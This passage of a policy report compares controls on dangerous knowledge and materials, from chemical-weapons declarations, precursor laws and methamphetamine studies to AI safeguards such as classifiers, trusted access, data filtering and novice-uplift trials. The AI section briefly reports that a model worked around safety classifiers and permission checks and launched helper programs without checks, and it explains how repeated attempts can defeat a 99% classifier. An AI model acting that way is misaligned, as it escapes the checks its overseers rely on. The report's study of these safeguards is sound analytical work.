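An AI model that explains how to make a weapon has no intent that a court would recognise, so under the bomb-teaching law prosecutors would have to look for a person or company with the required intent or knowledge. Suppose a user tells a hosted model about a planned attack and asks for help. If an employee reads the conversation and lets the model continue, the company's position resembles Arthur's. If only the model processed the conversation, it is much less clear that the company knew anything.

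A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge could therefore reward a company for not looking at what its users do. Judge Gregory objected in the Arthur case that juries may infer knowledge from a failure to investigate suspicious circumstances, which would weaken such a company's defence. The developer of an open-weight model has a simpler defence because it never sees the request. Its position resembles that of an author who learns of a violent reader only after publishing, and the Fourth Circuit said the knowledge offence does not cover that author.

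Section 58 avoids the problem because it applies no matter who or what wrote the document. A British user who saves a model's bomb-making instructions has a record of information useful to terrorists, just as if it had come from a book. The excuse for academic research should protect many people who test models for dangerous answers. It is less certain whether a company "possesses" instructions that its model could write but has not written.

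Restricting access is the easiest of the three designs to apply to a machine, because it does not depend on anybody's state of mind. The provider of a hosted model could require identification, limit how much a user may see and keep a record, as a reading room does. It could also limit how many scattered public facts the model assembles for one person, since such assembly was the Justice Department's worry about plant data. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider is there to enforce these limits.

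The 1999 Act is a limited legal precedent for such a rule, however, because it restricts records that the government holds. A law forbidding a private company to tell people the same facts would be closer to the order against *The Progressive*. Courts have also not settled when gun files or a machine's output count as speech. Private parties can restrict access without a law, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues did when they withheld the results of their 2022 study, in which an AI model for drug discovery generated toxic molecules.

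## Controls on the sale of precursor chemicals

Instructions for a bomb or a chemical weapon are of little use without the ingredients, so governments also control precursors. An international treaty requires governments to report on the chemicals most useful for weapons. European law restricts sales of some explosives precursors to private buyers, and until 2023 a US programme required high-risk chemical plants to guard their stocks. It is hard to tell how many attacks these rules have prevented. The best evidence on precursor controls comes from US drug policy, where researchers could track the number of drug laboratories, drug prices and hospital admissions.

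### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether members comply.

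The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, which countries developed or used mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals can help make a weapon but also have some lawful uses, and companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also help make a weapon, but industry makes them in bulk and uses them widely. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

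Companies report to the OPCW through their governments. In Britain, for example, companies, universities and public bodies send their figures to the government, which combines them into a national declaration, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Each OPCW member must declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the end of that year, and the coming year's planned work with scheduled chemicals before that year begins.

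Many governments submit their annual declarations to the OPCW late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 governments that met the March 2026 deadline for reporting on 2025. A year earlier, 76 met the deadline, and another 25 submitted their declarations over the following twelve months.

The exporting and importing countries both declare large shipments, so the OPCW can compare their records. For 2023, members declared 807 shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the records disagreed for 567 of them, or 70%, according to OPCW (2025). A mismatch may only mean that two customs offices recorded a shipment differently, but with so many innocent mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to notice. The much smaller trade in Schedule 1 chemicals is easier to follow, and both countries declared 28 of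 that year's 29 transfers.

### What the inspectors can see

The OPCW also sends inspectors to declared plants. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. The last column of the table shows how long an average plant would wait between visits, calculated by dividing the number of plants by the number of inspections.

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
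|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The OPCW monitors the most dangerous chemicals closely and the common ones very lightly. This is a sensible use of a small inspectorate, but a Schedule 3 plant could operate for decades without an inspection.

Most of the problems inspectors found in 2024 concerned paperwork. They asked for fuller declarations after 108 of the 200 inspections and raised issues that needed further attention after 11. Three times, a government's mistake in a declaration led them to a plant that was not subject to inspection.

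Routine inspections cover only the sites that governments declare. A member that suspects a secret site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none ever has. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

Syria showed how much a government could hide from inspectors. It joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed. But the OPCW could never establish that the declaration was complete. It documented many later chemical attacks and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. Its inspectors gained broad access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

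The treaty's largest measurable achievement is the destruction of 72,304 tons of declared chemical weapons, everything that its members had admitted to owning. It has less direct control over terrorists, because it binds governments, which then have to pass laws that bind their own citizens. Of the 24 countries in a UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, OPCW counts 14 with comprehensive laws of this kind, five with partial laws and five with none. (Two of those five have not joined the treaty.)

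### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Someone planning to build a bomb may need only a small amount of an ordinary product, and a treaty on industrial chemicals is unlikely to cover such a purchase. About 40% of terrorist attacks in 2015 and 2016 involved homemade explosives, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars shops and websites from selling certain precursors to members of the public above set concentrations. A national government can license a private person to buy some of them for a legitimate need. Business customers don't need a licence, but they must show who they are, what their trade is and what they want the chemical for.

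Sellers must also watch for suspicious purchases, such as an order from a customer who is vague about the intended use or won't show identification. They may refuse the sale and must report it to the authorities within 24 hours. The duty to report also applies to online marketplaces, and it covers a second list of chemicals that anyone may still buy.

This regulation replaced one from 2013, which also restricted sales to the public but let each country allow access through licences or registration. In its 2018 proposal for the new rules, the European Commission reported that the amount of precursors on sale to the public had fallen under the old ones. But EU legislators concluded in the new regulation's preamble that the old rules had ["not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring"](European Union) precursors.

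Reduced supply to the public measures compliance with the rules, but the attacks of 2015 and 2016 show that attackers could still get what they needed while the old rules were in force. There might have been more bombings without those rules. A review of the old regulation, summarised by the European Parliament, recommended sharing reports that are relevant to more than one country, passing better information from manufacturers to shops, and extending the rules to professional users.

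The figures that regulators can collect most easily would not show whether the new rules work better. A rise in reports of suspicious purchases could mean more plots or more alert shop staff. The number of licences shows how many private individuals still have legal access, but not whether any of them are dangerous. Test purchases from online marketplaces would be a good measure of compliance, since they show whether sellers will supply the chemical to an inspector without a licence. The share of attacks that involve homemade explosives comes closer to measuring harm, though it would also fall if attackers switched to another kind of weapon.

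### The lapsed US programme for chemical plants

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that hold them. By 2023 its cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA, had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the US government's audit office.

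Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones on fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to fix any failings. Those they found included alarm systems that nobody was monitoring and employees without complete background checks.

The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer break, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. When a law has an expiry date, one senator can cause it to lapse by delaying its renewal.

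The programme has not returned. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explains that the agency can no longer require plants to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. CISA offers voluntary help instead, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. In his 2026 budget, the president proposed cutting $40 million and 178 posts, citing the programme's end, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

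Plant owners and CISA officials told GAO that they most miss the checks against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on the list does not prove that anyone was. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

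CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of losing the programme. Inspectors could have returned to a sample of plants a year after the lapse to see how many had kept up their security, but the inspections had ended. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection data, but found that CISA no longer kept it in a reliable form.

### The 1995 disruption of methamphetamine supplies

Drug markets offer better evidence because drug use is common enough to measure every month. Methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, is made from chemicals rather than a crop, and few firms carry out the complex industrial process that produces its key precursors.

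In mid-1995 the US government abruptly cut the supply of those precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared the drug market and public health before and after the disruption.

| Measure | Change after the disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
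| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The early results are convincing because the disruption was sudden, and something else is unlikely to have halved hospital admissions at the same moment. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. As the thesis *Precursor to crime* points out, the study used data from California alone, so there was no unaffected state for comparison. Methamphetamine use had also been rising before 1995. If it would otherwise have kept rising, the disruption could still have reduced harm even though use returned to its old level.

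### Limits on sales at pharmacies

A decade later, states restricted the cold medicines that small laboratories were using as a source of precursors. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. A federal law applied similar rules nationwide in 2006.

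Because states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) could separate the effect of the laws from national trends in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police in one state found 20 laboratories a month before its law and 10 afterwards, while discoveries in a state without a law fell from 20 to 14. Discoveries in the first state would probably have fallen by six anyway, so its law accounts for the other four. The study made this kind of comparison across all the states, month by month. The same kind of test could show whether the federal rule on gun kits worked.

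The laws caused a 36% drop in the number of laboratories that police discovered. Many of these laboratories were small, so Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production capacity within the states fell by only about a quarter. The actual number of laboratories may have fallen by somewhat more than 36%, because some police departments used the logbooks to find suspects, which would have raised the share of laboratories they discovered.

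Drug use did not measurably change. Surveys were too small and infrequent to track drug use by state and month, so the researchers used the results of workplace drug tests and of tests on hospital patients. Neither set of tests showed a fall, the price of the drug did not rise, and drug arrests stayed about the same. However, neither group tested represents the whole population, and the workplace data ended in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year.

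The laws still did some good. Methamphetamine laboratories can catch fire and leave toxic waste, so closing them protects neighbours even if users buy as much of the drug as before. Dobkin and colleagues counted this as a policy success in itself.

### Other studies of precursor limits

Mississippi later went further and required a prescription for the same medicines. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found 65% fewer small methamphetamine laboratories than they estimated there would have been without the law. They found no evidence that the law affected the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that production might move out of the state.

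*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes a different side effect in the Czech Republic, where organised crime and foreign groups became more involved in a market of small producers after sales limits took effect. The limits did not clearly reduce poisonings.

Other evidence is more favourable. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine by a team under James K. Cunningham. The studies linked precursor rules to lower drug purity, fewer seizures, and less demand for treatment and hospital care. Because all twelve came from one team, independent studies with similar results would strengthen the case.

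The size of the disruption may explain why these findings differ. The 1995 action removed a large part of the supply at once, and users' health improved for a time. The pharmacy laws closed small laboratories that supplied only part of the market, so other producers had a smaller gap to fill.

### Why the laws held but drug use did not fall

The pharmacy study contains no evidence that shops ignored the law, and the laboratories would probably have stayed open if they had. The laws reduced production inside each state, but users could buy methamphetamine from elsewhere. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that laboratories below the largest size supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. It also reported that imports from Mexico rose around the time the states acted.

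Congress had already tightened the rules on precursors in 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000, and each time producers switched to a source that the rules did not yet cover, such as medicines sold in pharmacies. Each law could therefore succeed in restricting the sources it covered while the drug remained available.

Drug markets are especially good at this kind of substitution because they have steady customers and large profits. If one supplier disappears, another can earn money by replacing it, and users don't need to know any chemistry. Someone planning a single bombing usually has no such industry and may have to find the ingredients alone. Precursor controls may therefore work better against inexperienced attackers than the methamphetamine studies suggest. However, they also have to meet a higher standard, because a bomber needs to succeed only once, whereas a drug policy achieves a lot by cutting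 supply in half.

### What makes a material controllable

A material is easiest to control when few firms make it, few private individuals have a lawful use for it, and wrongdoers cannot easily replace it.

A government has fewer parties to supervise when a chemical has few makers. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the 1995 action succeeded because the supply of precursors was highly concentrated, and that it might be hard to repeat for heroin or cocaine. But the quick recovery suggests that having few known suppliers isn't enough. Governments that are willing to act must also be able to reach all the important makers, or buyers will turn to the makers they can't reach.

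If few private people need a material, a ban burdens few of them and suspicious orders stand out. The 28 Schedule 1 sites don't supply the general public. The pharmacy laws, by contrast, put people buying cold medicine through the same checks as drug producers. The EU's licences are a compromise for materials that only a few private people need, since the government has to examine only those buyers and can refuse everyone else.

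Whether a shortage lasts depends on how easily the chemical can be replaced. Methamphetamine's other ingredients have many substitutes with ordinary uses, according to Dobkin and colleagues, so restricting those ingredients would have achieved less. Gene-length DNA meets all three tests fairly well, which is one reason biosecurity specialists concentrate on its suppliers.

Regulators can count makers and lawful buyers before they pass a rule, but they may not learn how easily a material can be replaced until wrongdoers respond. In an illegal market, the price can give an early warning that a shortage is ending. In 1995 the price returned to normal within four months, while hospital admissions took up to 18 months to approach their old level. An agency that followed only admissions could have believed for many months that the shortage was continuing.

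## Controls on dangerous outputs from AI models

A chemical supplier learns what a customer wants to buy, but rarely why. The provider of a hosted AI model can read the request, and often the whole conversation, before releasing an answer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used that advantage to build several layers of safeguards, as their models became good enough at biology and computer security to help dangerous people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company cautiously assumes these models could significantly help someone with a science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think they could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

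### How a request passes through the safeguards

Suppose the vaccine laboratory that ordered a viral gene now asks a hosted model about the virus. The provider may start with only an email address and a means of payment, which is less than a DNA supplier learns about its customers. Providers reserve closer checks for users who want fewer restrictions.

The model may then refuse to answer. During training, developers reward it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. These aims conflict, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent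 Claude models. It was also more likely than one of those models, Opus 5, to accept a user's unverifiable claim to have permission. Users can get around refusals that depend on such claims by lying convincingly.

Classifiers provide a separate check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that look for forbidden subjects in requests and answers. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology. The laboratory still gets an answer, though a less expert one, so a false positive does less harm than it would on one of New York's future 3D printers, which would refuse the job.

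Providers continue monitoring conversations after the model answers, because one question about a toxin means little but fifty from the same account might reveal a plan. Storing conversations helps providers find such patterns. When Fable 5 came out in June, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review in his AI newsletter. This storage also means that companies have to trust the provider with any trade secrets in their conversations.

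Anthropic also monitors the model's own behaviour. During internal use, it found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, and in a few cases started helper programs without permission checks. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

A provider that finds misuse can close the account, report the user to the police or retrain the classifier. Closing an account stops one customer, who may then try another company or an open-weight model, while retraining the classifier affects everyone who tries the same thing. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses and has plans to respond quickly to new ones.

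People have nevertheless found ways past such safeguards, and one bypass led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic responded to the June bypass with a new classifier for Fable 5. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, the company retrained its biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which Anthropic researchers published that January, had described a more efficient classifier system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

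| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | Attempts with the June bypass that the new classifier blocks | How well it blocks other techniques |
| About 85% | Fall in biology requests sent to a weaker model | How many of the remaining diversions are mistakes |
| 0.05% | Ordinary requests refused by the January system | How many of the refusals are mistakes |

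A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous outputs is less reassuring if a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The provider therefore also needs to monitor blocked attempts, so that it can close the account before an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very likely harmless. This let the company release the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. The new classifier diverts 85% fewer biology requests, or about 150 for every 1,000 the old one diverted. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results gained the most.

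Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, then checked that it still "generally" caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, meaning those for work with both beneficial and harmful applications. A classifier can reduce false positives by becoming more accurate or by letting more requests through. To judge which happened here, readers would need to know what share of dangerous requests it caught before and after the change, and "generally" doesn't specify that.

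The amount of computing required seems manageable. The January system runs a light check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. This takes about one-fortieth of the computation of applying a full check to everything. The larger drawback is the effect on scientists. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for professional research.

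### One model with two sets of safeguards

Trusted access is meant to reduce that drawback by giving verified users abilities that a provider withholds from the public. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

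For the vaccine laboratory, the difference is in what happens to its virology question. Fable's classifier would probably flag it. If Anthropic approves the laboratory through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Mythos can answer the same question. Both versions cost the same, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. (A token is a word or part of one.)

With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model. It can also change or later withdraw a customer's permissions without changing the model. A gun-file publisher that screens its customers can't do this once they have downloaded a file.

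Fable, the public version, has all the abilities of Mythos, the restricted one, so if someone defeats Fable's classifiers, no gap in the model's knowledge would limit the answer. Access checks can also fail, since a thief could use an approved laboratory's account or an employee could misuse it. Monitoring therefore matters for Mythos customers too, even though each has passed a check.

Approving the people who need access can also be slow. Anthropic worked with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. While it enrolled the first participants, other researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its less capable Opus models.

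### OpenAI's separate biology model

OpenAI restricts biology partly by keeping a specialised model apart from its public ones. It released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, at first only to approved business customers in the United States, and in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out what an organisation must show:

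- It does legitimate research with a clear public benefit.
- It has rules and oversight to prevent misuse.
- It limits the model to approved users in a secure system.

The model's abilities help explain the caution. In one test, it had to predict how unpublished RNA sequences would behave, and the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of the human experts who had taken the test.

If such a model is kept off the public service, an ordinary user who gets past a classifier still can't reach it. But OpenAI's general models also contain a good deal of biological knowledge, so the company needs a separate arrangement for them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations that want to use those models in biology to describe themselves and their planned work. In a help page for a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges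 that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level of OpenAI's risk scale after the model found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. Vetted defenders can use a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak, according to Mathrubhumi's *Too dangerous for public?*.

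Both companies mostly vet organisations, which is sensible because an institution can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose. But this puts independent researchers and small laboratories at a disadvantage, much as DNA suppliers' checks disadvantage customers with few publications. Neither company said in its announcement how many applicants it had rejected, so it is hard to know how strict the checks are.

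### What remains for an open-weight model

None of these layers works once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer can only act before release. It can test how dangerous the model could become, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or keep the weights private.

A useful test of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will alter it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that this version still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk level. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. These results were a reasonable argument for publishing, but such a test covers only the methods available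 at the time, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a better one.

Removing dangerous material from the training data has a more lasting effect, because users can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering documents on hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

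In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects than removing documents, and it worked better as the models grew. In medicine, their largest filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered one trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

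These results are encouraging, but both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. A more capable model might work out some of what it was never taught. The 2025 study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if the request included it, and many current models can search the web. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere. Filtering also removes knowledge that honest biologists want, and a developer can't restore it for approved users by changing settings, as Anthropic can with Mythos.

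The third choice, not publishing a model's weights, prevents all these problems for that model unless someone steals the weights. Anthropic's measures for its strongest models include protection against theft, because a thief would have Mythos without any safeguards.

But a company can withhold only its own model. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the best hosted ones by some months. If the gap were nine months (an invented figure), a dangerous ability that appeared in a hosted model in June 2026 could be available without safeguards by March 2027. The US policy on DNA orders takes full effect seven months later, in October 2027. Withholding a model can therefore allow more time for controls on materials to take effect, though in this example the delay would be too short.

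### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

In June 2026, a US executive order set out a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

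The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the two models, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The State Department had used similar reasoning when it treated a gun file on a public website as an export. An AI account doesn't normally show its owner's citizenship, which is probably why Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone.

The order was much easier to enforce than the 2013 letter about gun files. One company, Anthropic, held both models on computers it controlled, so when it switched them off, the public had no copies to keep using. The government could also lift the restriction without having lost anything, and it did so after 19 days. Anthropic brought the models back on July 1 with the new classifier.

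The same ease made the measure indiscriminate. Every user lost access to both models for nearly three weeks because of a bypass that some might have exploited, although most users were doing nothing dangerous. Users could still switch to models from Anthropic's competitors or to open-weight models. A dangerous user could have done the same, though perhaps with a less capable model.

It isn't clear what a company must do to avoid another such order. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose details of its testing framework. Secrecy may protect details of weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government treats companies consistently. There is also no public evidence on whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. A count of attempts to use the bypass before June 12 would at least show whether it was a practical threat.

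### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

Other governments have mostly regulated how companies manage risk rather than list the answers a model may not give. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

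These laws matter for misuse because regulators can hold a company to the framework it publishes. Anthropic's framework, which it uses to comply with California's law and a European code of practice, covers its assessment of chemical and biological risks. But companies largely write their own frameworks, so a careful developer and a careless one may make quite different promises. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

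The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could therefore test whether a model's safeguards work, as NIST is due to test DNA screening.

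All these duties are easier to enforce when a model is hosted, because a regulator can order the provider to fix a classifier. New York's revenue threshold also exempts small developers that publish capable models.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The case for all these controls depends on whether a model's answers help people do things they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

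The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was harmless. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected far more successes when they planned the trial, as had a panel of experts and skilled forecasters.

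| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by the panel | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Results on the less demanding measures suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group also reached the step.

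Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

This may be partly because laboratory work is physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

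The results for written work are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The two findings are compatible, since a person can plan an experiment correctly and still fail to carry it out. Together, they suggest that AI has so far spread knowledge more than manual skill.

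The laboratory result may not hold for newer models. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks of the trial. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed some obstacles a real attacker would face.

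Anthropic's newer exercises use current models but are weaker evidence. Its testers asked teams to plan difficult scientific projects in 16 hours with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages reporting that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. But the exercises had no comparison group working without AI, people may overestimate how much a tool helped them, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

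A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more informative, but it would have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Fewer would be enough if the newer models help much more than that, or if participants had longer to finish.

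## Which controls proved enforceable, and what carries over to AI

The nine controls differ widely on the six questions about enforcement.

| Control | How many parties must comply? | Can people copy the thing at no cost? | Can the controller see the user? | Can anyone test compliance? | Does the law allow it? | Did anyone measure an effect on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export law on gun files | One known publisher, then countless holders of copies | Yes | Only if the publisher screens visitors | Only on known websites | Unsettled | No |
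| New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files | Anyone who sends a file into the state | Yes | Rarely | Only on known websites | In force, with the free speech question open | No |
| Federal rule on gun parts kits | Kit makers and sellers | No | Yes, through background checks | Yes, by buying a kit | Congress authorised it, but one judge found it unconstitutional | No, only counts of recovered guns |
| Blocks on 3D printers | Printer makers and shops | No | No, only the file | Yes, once a standard exists | No court has ruled | Not yet in force |
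| Voluntary DNA screening | Roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA | No | Yes | No agreed test | Yes | No |
| 2026 US policy on DNA | Suppliers and holders of federal grants | No | Yes | Yes, if NIST gets the money | Yes, as a condition of grants | Not yet in full effect |
| Laws on chemical information | From a few officials to anyone with a copy | Yes | In reading rooms, but rarely elsewhere | In reading rooms, and partly elsewhere | Depends on the country and on intent | No |
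| Precursor controls | Few makers of some chemicals, many shops | No | Often, through identity checks | Yes | Yes | Yes for drugs, no for attacks |
| Safeguards on AI models | A few providers, or anyone with a copy of open weights | Open weights only | Hosted models only | Mostly for hosted models | Yes for a company's own rules, less clear for government orders | No |

### What the enforceable controls had in common

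Controls were easiest to enforce on those who still held what others wanted and could refuse to provide it. These include DNA suppliers, sellers of gun kits, the reading rooms for chemical accident data and providers of hosted AI models. Regulators can find them, and they have customers or funding to lose. Enforcement was least successful where copies had already spread among people nobody could identify.

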